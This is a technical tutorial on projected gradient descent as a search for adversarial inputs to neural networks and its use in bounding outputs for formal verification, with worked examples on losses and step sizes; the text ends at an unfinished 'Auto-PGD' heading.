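# Projected gradient descent as a search for adversarial inputs, and its use in setting verification thresholds

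## The search problem, the PGD algorithm and what its answer proves

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an optimisation method that can be used to search for an input on which a neural network behaves as badly as possible. It starts from some input, computes how a small change in each part of that input would affect the output, and moves the input a short way in the direction that makes the output worse. If the new input is outside the range the tester allows, PGD brings it back into that range. It repeats these steps, usually tens or hundreds of times.

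Researchers use PGD mostly to test image classifiers against small, deliberate distortions. They also use it in formal verification, where a program called a verifier tries to prove that some output of a network never exceeds a limit. Someone has to pick that limit first, and the highest value PGD finds for the output is a natural starting point.

### Adversarial examples and the allowed set

A trained image classifier is a fixed function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one score, or logit, for each class. The class with the highest score becomes the label. Training uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of an error measure with respect to the network's weights. Backpropagation can also compute the gradient with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. This gives the rate at which the output changes as each pixel gets brighter.

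In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used this kind of optimisation to alter correctly classified images, by amounts too small to see, until the network mislabelled them. They called the results adversarial examples. Random noise is far less effective. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, about half the images kept their correct label under Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, which left the digits hardly readable, while optimised distortions with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits, which is the reason to search with gradients instead.

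The search is usually limited to inputs x within some radius ε of a given input c, and distance is most often measured in the L∞ or L2 norm. The L∞ ball is a box in which every coordinate of x lies within ε of the same coordinate of c, so all pixels may change by up to ε at the same time. In the L2 ball, the straight-line distance ‖x − c‖₂ is at most ε, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others. In both cases the input must also be valid, which for an image means that every pixel stays between 0 and 1 (or 0 and 255, depending on the encoding).

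The radius means little without the pixel scale. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a radius of 0.3 for handwritten digits with pixels between 0 and 1. For small colour photographs they used 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale. They also point out that a radius above 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale lets an attacker turn any image uniformly grey. No classifier could tell those grey images apart, so errors on them would reveal nothing about the classifier being tested.

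The search also needs an objective f, a single number computed from the network's output that the search aims to maximize. For a classifier, f can be the training loss or the logit margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one. The margin is positive when the wrong class scores higher. The method also applies to networks that aren't classifiers. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) applies projected steps to networks that predict the solutions of physical equations. Its objective is the gap between the network's prediction and a numerical solver's answer on the same input.

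With the allowed set S and the objective fixed, the problem is to find the true maximum

f* = max f(x) over all x in S.

A maximum exists whenever f is continuous and S is closed and bounded, as both balls are. Finding it is hard because f can have many local maxima.

### The PGD update

Write xₜ for the current point, ∇f(xₜ) for the gradient there and η for the step size. For the L∞ ball, with pixels between 0 and 1, one step of PGD is

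x′ = xₜ + η · sign(∇f(xₜ))

xₜ₊₁ = clip(x′) to the range from max(0, c − ε) to min(1, c + ε), coordinate by coordinate.

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel with a nonzero derivative moves by exactly η. Clipping then moves any pixel outside its permitted range to the nearest end of that range. For example, if a pixel's original value is 0.95 and ε = 0.1, its permitted range runs from 0.85, the lower limit of the ball, to 1, the largest valid pixel value. A step that takes this pixel to 1.02 is clipped to 1.

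The step uses only the sign of each derivative because the box limits each coordinate separately. Close to xₜ, a small move d changes the objective by roughly the sum of dᵢ times the i-th derivative. If each dᵢ can be at most η in size, the best move changes every coordinate by the full η in the direction of its derivative's sign, however small the derivative is. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and used it to explain why invisible changes do so much damage. For a linear function, the gain is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays the same. Zero-mean noise produces no gain on average because its contributions cancel.

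For logistic regression, a linear model, a single sign step of size ε is exactly the worst perturbation in the box if we ignore the pixel limits. Goodfellow and colleagues applied this step with ε = 0.25 to a model that distinguished 3s from 7s, and its error rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network is approximately linear only near any given input, so PGD takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

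For the L2 ball both halves of the update change:

x′ = xₜ + η · ∇f(xₜ) / ‖∇f(xₜ)‖₂

δ = x′ − c

xₜ₊₁ = c + min(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂) · δ, followed by clipping to valid pixel values.

Dividing the gradient by its length makes every step η long, however steep the slope is. The step keeps the gradient's proportions, so the pixels with the largest gradients change most. If the new point lies outside the ball, the method shrinks the whole displacement from the centre until its length is ε. With ε = 0.25, a displacement of (0.3, 0.4), whose length is 0.5, becomes (0.15, 0.2). *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes the same combination of normalised gradient, rescaling and clipping.

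Both corrections are projections, meaning they return the nearest point of the ball. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo derive each in one line. The squared distance to a point in a box is a sum of one term per coordinate, so clipping each coordinate to its own limits minimises the sum. For a ball centred at the origin, the nearest point is the original vector shortened without changing its direction.

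The valid pixel range slightly complicates projection for the L2 ball. An L∞ ball restricted to valid pixels is still a box, so one clip gives the exact nearest point. An L2 ball restricted in the same way is no longer a ball, and rescaling followed by clipping may not give the nearest point. But because c is itself a valid image, clipping never moves a coordinate further from c, so the result is still in the allowed set, which is enough for the search.

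A run of T updates produces T + 1 points, counting the start. The PGD estimate m is the largest value of f over all these points and all restarts, which are fresh runs from new starting points. Short implementations often return only the last point, which may not be the best. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes that sign steps can fail to converge even on convex problems, which are generally easier to optimize. Keeping a running maximum takes almost no extra computation.

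### Where the method came from

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε from the original image. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced the basic iterative method, which also starts at the original image but takes repeated small steps and clips after each one. Mądry and colleagues recognised this procedure as projected gradient descent on the negative of the loss, which is why it is called "descent" even though it increases the loss. They started it from random points in the ball and based their training procedure on it.

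At the same radius, their digit classifier was 95.6% accurate under the one-step method and 89.3% accurate under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. The method has changed little since. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tests classifiers of clothing images with 20 sign steps of 0.25ε from a uniformly random start, clips to the ball and to valid pixels, and keeps the worst of three restarts for each image.

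### A function small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with one input, two hidden units and one output:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 3 · ReLU(−x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns its argument if it is positive and zero otherwise. The allowed set is the ball of radius 1 around c = 0, which in one dimension is the interval from −1 to 1 for both the L∞ and L2 norms. The valid range is all real numbers, so only the ball limits the input.

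The function has three straight pieces. Above 0, only the first unit is active and f(x) = x, which rises to a local maximum of 1 at x = 1. Between −0.5 and 0, both units return zero and the function is flat. Below −0.5, only the second unit is active and f(x) = −3x − 1.5, which rises towards the left and reaches the true maximum, f* = 1.5, at x = −1.

Here is PGD with η = 0.25 from a start at 0.3:

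| Step | x | f(x) | Slope | After the sign step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

From step 3 on, each step pushes the point out to 1.25 and the projection returns it to 1. The estimate is m = 1, a third below the true maximum. In the table, the objective rises at every step until the point reaches the boundary and then levels off, as it also would in a successful run.

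A start at −0.6 has the same initial value, f = 0.3, but ends at a different peak. The slope there is −3, so the sign step moves left, first to −0.85, where f = 1.05, and then to −1.10, which the projection brings back to −1, where f = 1.5. Every other start below −0.5 also ends at this peak, and every other start above 0 ends at the other one.

A search that starts at −0.2 stays there, at f = 0, however many steps it runs, because the gradient and its sign are both zero. (The L2 version would divide zero by zero, so programs usually add a tiny constant to the denominator.) The basic iterative method, which starts at the original input in the centre of the interval, x = 0, would also get stuck. The function has a kink there, and the common software libraries set the derivative of ReLU at zero to zero. Random starts and restarts are meant to keep the search from ending at the wrong peak or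 getting stuck on a flat stretch.

### What the number proves

For any objective and any allowed set, the PGD estimate m, the true maximum f* and a certified upper bound u satisfy

m ≤ f* ≤ u.

The left half holds because m is the value of f at an input in the allowed set, and the maximum over the set is at least as large as the value at any member. The argument does not use gradients. A poor step size, an unlucky start or a misleading gradient can make m too low, but not too high. The bound requires only that the point lies in the allowed set and that the program evaluates f on the same network that the claim is about.

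How close m comes to f* is a separate, empirical question. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that better maxima are hard for gradient methods to find, but granted that isolated maxima with much larger values might exist. This possibility matters more for proof than for security testing, because an attacker who also relies on gradients may never find such a maximum, but its existence would make a statement about every allowed input false.

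The right half requires a verifier, which analyzes whole regions of inputs at once. When exact analysis would take too much computation, the verifier uses a set that contains every output the network can produce on the region and possibly others. The maximum over this set is therefore at least the true maximum. In the example, the first term of f is at most 1 and the second is at most 1.5, so f cannot exceed 2.5. This bound is sound but loose, because the first term peaks at x = 1 and the second at x = −1, and no input achieves both maxima.

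When the search starts at 0.3, the inequality m ≤ f* ≤ u becomes 1 ≤ 1.5 ≤ 2.5. The gap between m and u is 1.5, of which 0.5 comes from the search and 1 from the verifier. Someone who sees only m and u cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the search and how much from the verifier. If m and u are equal, both equal f*.

Zico Kolter and Aleksander Mądry's tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* describes three approaches: local search for a lower bound, combinatorial optimisation for the exact value, and relaxation to an easier problem for an upper bound. Verifiers use the second and third. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) makes the corresponding distinction between complete and incomplete verifiers. An incomplete verifier works only with the enlarged collection of outputs, so it either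 proves the property or returns "unknown". In the example, an incomplete verifier that has only the bound 2.5 returns "unknown" for the claim f ≤ 2, although the claim is true. A complete verifier works with the exact set and, given enough time, returns either a proof or a counterexample, which is an allowed input that breaks the property. It would prove f ≤ 2, and for the false claim f ≤ 1.2 it would return an input such as x = −1. This can take a very long time, and under a time limit a complete verifier also leaves some questions open.

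If PGD pushes the logit margin above zero, the classifier is not robust at that input. If PGD fails to do so, the input counts as robust in the published accuracy, even though the search may have missed an adversarial perturbation. Accuracy under PGD is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation. The 95.6% and the 89.3% for the digit classifier were both correct upper bounds, and the 89.3% was tighter.

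### Two numbers that one might choose

A verifier tries to prove that f(x) ≤ τ for every x within ε of c. Either the input radius ε or the output threshold τ can be the unknown.

In some applications, the set of inputs is fixed and the engineer has to choose the threshold τ. For example, a controller may have to work over a known range of positions and speeds, and the engineer wants the smallest output limit that holds throughout. That limit must be at least m, because the search has already found an input that exceeds any lower limit. For classifiers, the threshold on the logit margin is zero by definition, and the unknown is usually the largest radius within which no wrong class wins. Szegedy and colleagues posed their original problem in this second form, looking for the smallest distortion that produces a given wrong label, whereas Mądry and colleagues fixed the radius and maximised the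 loss inside it.

The two forms are connected because enlarging the ball never lowers the maximum of f. For a given τ, there is therefore a critical radius below which the property holds and above which it fails. A solver that checks the property at a fixed radius can find the critical radius by binary search, as Tjeng and colleagues note.

A search gives a lower bound on the maximum output but an upper bound on the critical radius, and a verifier does the reverse. In the example, suppose τ = 0.9 and the radius ε varies between 0.5 and 1. The true maximum is the larger of ε, from the right-hand side, and 3(ε − 0.5), from the left. It reaches 0.9 at ε = 0.8, so that is the critical radius. A search that only climbs to the right finds no violation until ε passes 0.9. At ε = 0.85, for example, it returns a maximum of 0.85, although f(−0.85) = 1.05. The loose verifier, which adds the two terms,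 can prove the property only up to ε = 0.6, where its bound is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. The critical radius therefore lies between the verifier's 0.6 and the search's 0.9. A weak search underestimates the maximum output and overestimates the safe radius, and both errors make the network look safer than it is.

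## Choosing the quantity to maximise

PGD chooses the direction of each step using only the gradient of the objective, so a poor objective can misdirect every step even when the step size is well tuned. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compares the effects of changing the objective and the step size on 43 image classifiers built to resist L∞ perturbations. The best fixed-step PGD that maximised cross-entropy, a common training loss, left an average accuracy of 54.84%, where lower accuracy means a stronger search. A version that adjusts its step size automatically lowered this to 54.00%. Keeping the fixed step but maximising the logit margin lowered it to 50.42%.

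### Three losses for a classifier

Write zᵢ for the logit of class i and y for the right class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The three common objectives are:

cross-entropy = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

logit margin = (largest wrong logit) − z_y

difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) = logit margin / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Croce and Hein introduced the third quantity. It always has the same sign as the margin, and it lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified input.

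Unlike these two, cross-entropy has no fixed value that separates right labels from wrong ones. It equals log(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − z_y)), summed over the wrong classes, so every wrong class adds to it, even one whose logit is far below the highest. Suppose there are ten classes and all nine wrong logits are 1 below the right one. The predicted label is correct and the cross-entropy is 1.46. If one wrong logit is 1 above the right one and the other eight are far below, the predicted label is wrong and the cross-entropy is 1.31. A program that keeps whichever of these two inputs has the higher cross-entropy would discard the counterexample.

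### Confident networks and scaled logits

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the input is

Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ (over the wrong classes) − (1 − p_y) ∇z_y.

The wrong-class probabilities add up to 1 − p_y, so the whole gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the right class. Multiplying all logits by a constant greater than 1 makes a network more confident without changing the labels it predicts. The table shows this scaling for an input with three logits, with the right class listed first.

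| Logits | 1 − p_y | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, −1 | 0.13 | 0.14 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 30, 10, −10 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −20 | −0.5 |
| 300, 100, −100 | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | −200 | −0.5 |

Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant leaves the DLR loss unchanged. It multiplies the margin and its gradient by the same constant, so the gradient's sign, and therefore the L∞ step, does not change.

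In exact arithmetic a tiny cross-entropy gradient would do little harm, because the L∞ step uses only the gradient's sign and the L2 step divides by its length. But networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, which has no positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵. In the last row the computed gradient is exactly zero, so the search can't move. In the middle row p_y rounds to 1, so the computed weight on the right class is zero, while the leading wrong class keeps its weight of 2 × 10⁻⁹. The step still raises the wrong class's score but takes no account of the right class's.

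Croce and Hein showed this effect on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With the original logits, the gradient was zero at almost every pixel, and 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same search work. In their main evaluation, the classifier was 81.30% accurate on unaltered images and 79.67% under the cross-entropy search, which made it look almost perfectly robust. A search using DLR reduced its accuracy to 44.50%.

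Cross-entropy can also be repaired by rescaling the logits. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to underflow and rounding. An earlier loss divides all logits by the gap between the top two, treating that gap as a constant when differentiating, and then applies cross-entropy. This makes 1 − p_y equal to 0.33 in every row of the table. Yu and colleagues build on this loss by calculating the best scaling factor instead of fixing the rescaled gap at 1. Their version outperformed cross-entropy, the margin and DLR on handwritten digits and two sets of colour photographs.

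If a program doesn't take the sign of the gradient, problems appear much sooner. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a published defence whose own evaluation found that, at a radius of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and over 32% with the margin loss. The paper attributes this difference to a missing sign function. The size of a cross-entropy gradient can vary by several orders of magnitude, and without the sign the step length varies with it.

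The margin is a reasonable default, but it isn't safe to use alone. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that it was the most reliable single loss on average but did worse than cross-entropy on some models. Alternating cross-entropy with the margin during a run lowered accuracy by a further 1.05 percentage points on average, and alternating cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by 1.39. In Croce and Hein's tests, the margin was up to 21 points worse than DLR on one model and never more than 5 points better. Since every search gives a valid lower bound, a tester can run two losses and keep the better result.

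### One search or one per wrong class

The margin contains a maximum over the wrong classes, so only the highest-scoring wrong class at the current point affects its gradient. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, show how this can send the search in the wrong direction, using a linear classifier with one input and three classes. As the input increases, one wrong class's score gets closer to the right class's score but can't exceed it within the allowed interval. As the input decreases, the other wrong class's score does exceed it. A search that starts where the first wrong class scores higher moves to the end of the interval and stops there, with the input still correctly classified. Half of random starts fail this way, so the probability that at least one of two runs succeeds is 75%.

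Their alternative, MultiTargeted, fixes a wrong class t for each run and maximises z_t − z_y. Two runs, one per wrong class, always succeed in the example. The approach loses nothing in principle, because the order of two maxima doesn't matter:

max over x of max over t of (z_t − z_y) = max over t of max over x of (z_t − z_y).

If the network is linear over a convex allowed set, each z_t − z_y is also linear and every local maximum is global, so one run per wrong class is guaranteed to find the true maximum. This guarantee does not hold for deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues construct cases in which maximising the ordinary margin works better.

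Targeting every wrong class takes K − 1 runs for K classes, which means nine for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. A tester can reduce the number of runs by targeting only the wrong classes with the highest scores. On three ImageNet classifiers, two target classes were enough to beat ordinary PGD with the same amount of computation.

With 180,000 gradient evaluations per image for each method, MultiTargeted was modestly stronger than ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10. It lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' classifier to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% under PGD, and that of a second classifier to 53.07%, compared with 53.70%. On Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, PGD was slightly stronger, lowering accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% under MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues found that this network is far from linear near its inputs, and concluded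 that using many starting points matters more for it than the choice of loss.

Other networks show larger differences. Croce and Hein compared nine targeted DLR runs with five untargeted ones. Excluding the digit classifiers, the targeted runs gave lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases, once by more than 12 points. (For targeted runs, they changed the denominator to the largest logit minus the average of the third and fourth largest.) For the overconfident classifier described above, targeting lowered accuracy from 44.50% to 41.16%, while replacing cross-entropy lowered it by 35 points.

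Targeting can also change which of two networks looks better. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) compared a network trained on PGD examples with one trained to behave almost linearly around each input. The PGD-trained network had higher accuracy under an untargeted search (53.96% to 52.99%) but lower accuracy under a targeted search run once per class (48.79% to 51.13%).

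### Properties with several conditions

Verifiers prove many properties other than correct classification, and most of them work on a single number. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, describe how to reduce a property to one. If the property is a single limit, such as "2z₁ − z₂ never exceeds 5", they add a final layer that computes the difference between the two sides. Here that is the violation v = 2z₁ − z₂ − 5, which is positive when the limit is broken. (Bunel and colleagues use the opposite sign and look for a minimum.)

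A property often consists of several limits that must all hold. The objective is then the largest violation, max(v₁, …, vₙ). *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives the same construction for any list of linear limits on the outputs. The logit margin is an example, with one violation zᵢ − z_y for each wrong class. MultiTargeted therefore also works here, with one run per limit.

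Other properties fail only if several conditions hold together. Suppose a network predicts a boiler's temperature and sets its relief valve, and the only forbidden outcome is a prediction above 80 degrees with the valve less than 0.2 open. The violations are v₁ = temperature − 80 and v₂ = 0.2 − opening, and the objective is min(v₁, v₂), which is positive only if both are. At 90 degrees with the valve 0.3 open, it is min(10, −0.1) = −0.1, so the property holds at that input. Maximising v₁ and v₂ in separate runs would not show whether the property fails, because each run could find a positive value at a different input.

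The two forms can be nested. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that each specification described the counterexamples as a list of alternatives, each with conditions that must hold together. The matching objective is a maximum of minima. Bunel and colleagues' formulas instead describe the property that should hold, so it is easy to confuse the maxima and minima. "A or B" fails only when both A and B fail, so "or" in a property becomes a minimum of violations, and "and" becomes a maximum. For verifiers that accept only certain kinds of property, *DNNV* (2021) translates a general property into an equivalent set of problems that the chosen verifier supports.

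### How a minimum blocks the search

The gradient of min(v₁, v₂) is the gradient of whichever violation is smaller, and the other has no influence on the step. A step that improves the smaller violation may therefore undo progress on the larger one. Take two inputs a and b, each between −1 and 1, and

f = min(2a − b, 2b − a).

The true maximum is 1, at a = b = 1. If PGD starts at a = 0.01, b = 0 with η = 0.1, the second term is smaller. Its gradient is (−1, 2), so the sign step lowers a and raises b, giving (−0.09, 0.10). There the first term is smaller and its gradient is (2, −1), so the next step returns to (0.01, 0). The search alternates between these two points forever, and its best value is −0.01. Smaller steps hardly help, because every step leaves a + b at 0.01, and on that line f never exceeds 0.005.

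The units also matter. In the boiler example, v₁ is in degrees and v₂ is a fraction. If the prediction is 5 degrees too low and the valve is 0.1 too far open, the minimum is −5 and the step depends only on the temperature. Dividing v₁ by 100 doesn't change its sign but makes it −0.05, so the minimum becomes −0.1 and the step depends only on the valve.

Researchers who train networks to obey logical rules have the same difficulty. They call a way of combining conditions "shadow-lifting" if improving any one condition improves the total. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) defines this as a positive derivative with respect to each condition when the others are equal, and notes that no logic that uses min or max for "and" is shadow-lifting. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) gives an example with truth values between 0 and 1: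 the minimum is 0.1 both for the pair 0.1 and 1.0 and for the pair 0.1 and 0.2. Addition and multiplication would give different results for the two pairs, but neither can safely replace the minimum when negative values mean violated conditions. The sum 3 + (−1) is positive although one condition fails, and the product (−2) × (−1) is positive although both fail.

A smooth minimum works better:

smin(v₁, v₂) = −(1/p) · log(exp(−p·v₁) + exp(−p·v₂)).

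*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci et al., 2026) uses this function and a matching smooth maximum, both of which approach the exact versions as p grows. The function's gradient is a weighted average of the two violations' gradients, with more weight on the smaller violation. In the example with p = 1, the starting weights are 0.49 and 0.51, the average gradient is about (0.48, 0.52), and the sign step raises both a and b. The search then reaches (1, 1). A very large p would bring back the original problem.

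### Maximising what the verifier will bound

The search should maximise the same quantity that the verifier will bound. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats the specification as an extra output layer merged into the network, so PGD can run on the same network that the verifier receives.

If the two quantities differ, the inequality m ≤ f* no longer applies, because m and f* measure different things. A cross-entropy of 1.46, for example, cannot be used to set a limit on the margin. The same inputs count as counterexamples under DLR and the margin, but the two can rank other inputs differently. Logits of 3, 2 and −5, with the correct class first, have a margin of −1 and a DLR of −0.125. Logits of 3, 2.2 and 2 have a higher margin, −0.8, but a lower DLR, also −0.8. A search that keeps the input with the highest DLR would keep the first and report too low a maximum margin.

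Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, studied systems that pick one of several classifiers at random for each input. Running PGD on the classifiers' average loss in effect attacks a blended classifier that may not be in the system, and it can fail to fool any of the classifiers even when a different perturbation would fool one.

A different loss can still supply the direction of each step. Gowal and colleagues' general algorithm computes gradients from a substitute loss, but evaluates every point with the loss of interest and keeps the best one. The same precaution makes smooth functions safe to use. A smooth maximum of n violations can exceed the exact maximum by up to log(n)/p, so with p = 1, two violations of −0.1 give +0.59, a false alarm. Evaluating the exact maximum at the same input gives −0.1, a valid lower bound.

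## Choosing the step size and the number of iterations

The step size multiplied by the number of steps limits how far a search can travel, and the step size alone limits how precisely it can stop. Long steps therefore overshoot peaks, while short steps may use up all the iterations before the search reaches one.

### Crossing the allowed set

The L∞ ball lets each pixel vary over a range of width 2ε. With ε = 8/255 and η = 2/255, a pixel takes eight steps to cross this range and four to reach either end from the centre. A run of T steps can reach any point in the ball from any starting point only if Tη is at least 2ε. In practice, the run needs more steps because the gradient's sign changes along the way.

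*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) shows that PGD can be weaker than a one-step attack when its steps are too short. In an earlier test on two sets of cybersecurity data, PGD had done less damage than the single full step of the fast gradient sign method. Ten PGD steps of 0.01 can move an input by at most 0.1, which is only a third of the way to the edge of the allowed region when ε = 0.30. PGD became steadily stronger as the step size grew, and did more damage than the one-step method at step sizes of 0.05 and above. The paper attributes the problem to the way tabular data is scaled and recommends a step size of η = ε/T. But the arithmetic is the same for any data, and ε/T is the smallest step size that lets a coordinate starting in the centre reach the edge, which it does only on the last step. A coordinate that starts at the opposite edge gets only halfway across.

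If the allowed set is a box with unequal sides, such as a position within 1 metre and a speed within 10 metres per second, no single step size suits both coordinates. The step in each coordinate should be a fraction of that coordinate's range.

### Settling on a peak

The function f(x) = −|x − 0.37|, for x between 0 and 1, has a maximum of 0 at x = 0.37. Its slope is 1 to the left of the peak and −1 to the right, so a sign step always moves x by exactly η in the direction of the peak. Starting from 0 with η = 0.1, the search visits 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, then alternates between 0.3 and 0.4. The values there are −0.07 and −0.03, so the PGD estimate is −0.03 however long the search runs.

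When the search alternates between two points on either side of a peak, the points are one step size η apart, so the nearer one is at most η/2 from the peak. Halving η halves this maximum distance, although the actual distance may shrink by less. With η = 0.05, the search alternates between 0.35 and 0.40, and the best value it finds is −0.02.

A very small step from the beginning would be accurate but slow. With η = 0.00625, the search takes 59 steps to reach its closest point, 0.36875. A search that starts with η = 0.1 and halves the step each time it passes the peak reaches the same point in eight steps:

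| Step | η | x | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.03 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.35 | −0.02 |
| 6 | 0.025 | 0.375 | −0.005 |
| 7 | 0.0125 | 0.3625 | −0.0075 |
| 8 | 0.00625 | 0.36875 | −0.00125 |

Halving the step too early is worse than not halving it at all. If the search halved its step after every move from the start, it would travel 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which never adds up to more than 0.2, so it would stop well short of the peak.

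Overshooting does no harm when a pixel's best value is at an end of its range, because clipping puts the pixel exactly there. When the best values lie inside the range, the errors from overshooting add up across pixels. If f is the sum of −|xᵢ − aᵢ| over n pixels, the search can fall short of the maximum of f by as much as nη/2.

On smooth functions too, any fixed step length eventually becomes too long to guarantee an improvement as the search nears a peak inside the allowed set. Suppose the gradient g changes by at most L per unit of distance. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) shows that one normalised step of length η can then add at most η‖g‖ + Lη²/2 to the objective. Under the same assumption, a step that stays inside the allowed set adds at least η‖g‖ − Lη²/2. This lower limit is positive only if η is less than 2‖g‖/L, which approaches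 zero near the peak because ‖g‖ does.

### Sign, raw-gradient and Adam updates

The simplest update, x + η∇f(x), uses the gradient as it is. It does badly when a few pixels have large derivatives and many have small ones. Let

f = x + 0.01 · (y₁ + … + y₃₀₀₀),

with every coordinate between −1 and 1, and start at 0 with η = 0.1. Ten sign steps take every coordinate to 1 and f to its maximum of 31. Ten raw-gradient steps take x to 1 but each y only to 0.01, so f reaches 1.3.

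An advantage of raw steps is that they shrink automatically near a smooth peak. But a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so a peak inside the allowed set is usually a kink, where the slope changes direction without first getting smaller. For example, the raw gradient of −|x − 0.37| is always 1 or −1, so the raw update alternates exactly as the sign update does.

Adam, an optimiser used mostly to train networks, keeps a running average of each coordinate's derivative and divides it by the square root of a running average of the derivative's square. A coordinate whose derivative stays constant moves by η per step, as under the sign update. If the derivative keeps changing sign, the average shrinks and so does the step. On −|x − 0.37| with η = 0.1 and the usual averaging constants, Adam overshoots to 0.47, turns back, and lands on 0.368 at step ten, where f is −0.002. It then keeps swinging around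 the peak by a few hundredths. Unlike the sign update, it doesn't keep returning to the same two points, so it has more chances to land close to the peak.

Qin and colleagues report that searching with Adam was consistently stronger than searching with the sign of the gradient, but they give no figures that isolate the effect. Their tables compare 20 sign steps with 200 Adam steps and 20 restarts, and the two searches also use different losses.

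### Schedules for shrinking the step

Most schedules begin with long steps and finish with short ones. For their untargeted searches, Qin and colleagues used Adam with a step size of 0.1 for the first 100 steps, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. Their radius was 8/255, or about 0.031. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a full step of 0.1 is longer than the width of the ball, so early steps can move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. The later step sizes are about a third and a thirtieth of the radius. They found that reducing the step size helped especially on networks with misleading gradients, but they kept it at 0.1 throughout when they ran a separate search for each wrong class.

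Other schedules shrink the step gradually. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* applies AdaGrad, which divides the step size by √t at step t and rescales each coordinate according to the size of its past gradients. Steps of η/√t shrink towards zero, but their sum keeps growing, roughly as 2η√t, so the search can still reach distant points. The method has a convergence guarantee, but guarantees of this kind assume convexity, which neural networks lack. The search in *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) uses cosine decay, which shrinks the step slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end. It follows the sign of an accumulated gradient, and divides each new gradient by its mean absolute size so that an unusually steep point doesn't dominate the sum.

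A random step size can also break the alternation. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) draws a separate step size for every pixel at every iteration, uniformly between 0 and 2a, so the average is a. The method was tested on two classifiers that Mądry and colleagues had released. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy under each search, where lower accuracy means a stronger search.

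| Classifier | Steps | Fixed step | Random step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour photographs | 20 | 47.04% | 45.92% |
| Colour photographs | 100 | 45.29% | 45.20% |
| Digits | 100 | 92.52% | 91.68% |
| Digits | 500 | 91.91% | 91.00% |

On the digits, 100 steps of random size were more effective than 500 of fixed size. On the photographs, the advantage of random sizes fell from 1.12 points at 20 steps to 0.09 at 100. Chiang and colleagues describe the advantage as growing with the number of steps, which doesn't match the photograph results. Random sizes seem most useful when there are few steps or when PGD tends to get stuck, as it does with the digit classifier.

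### Auto-PGD

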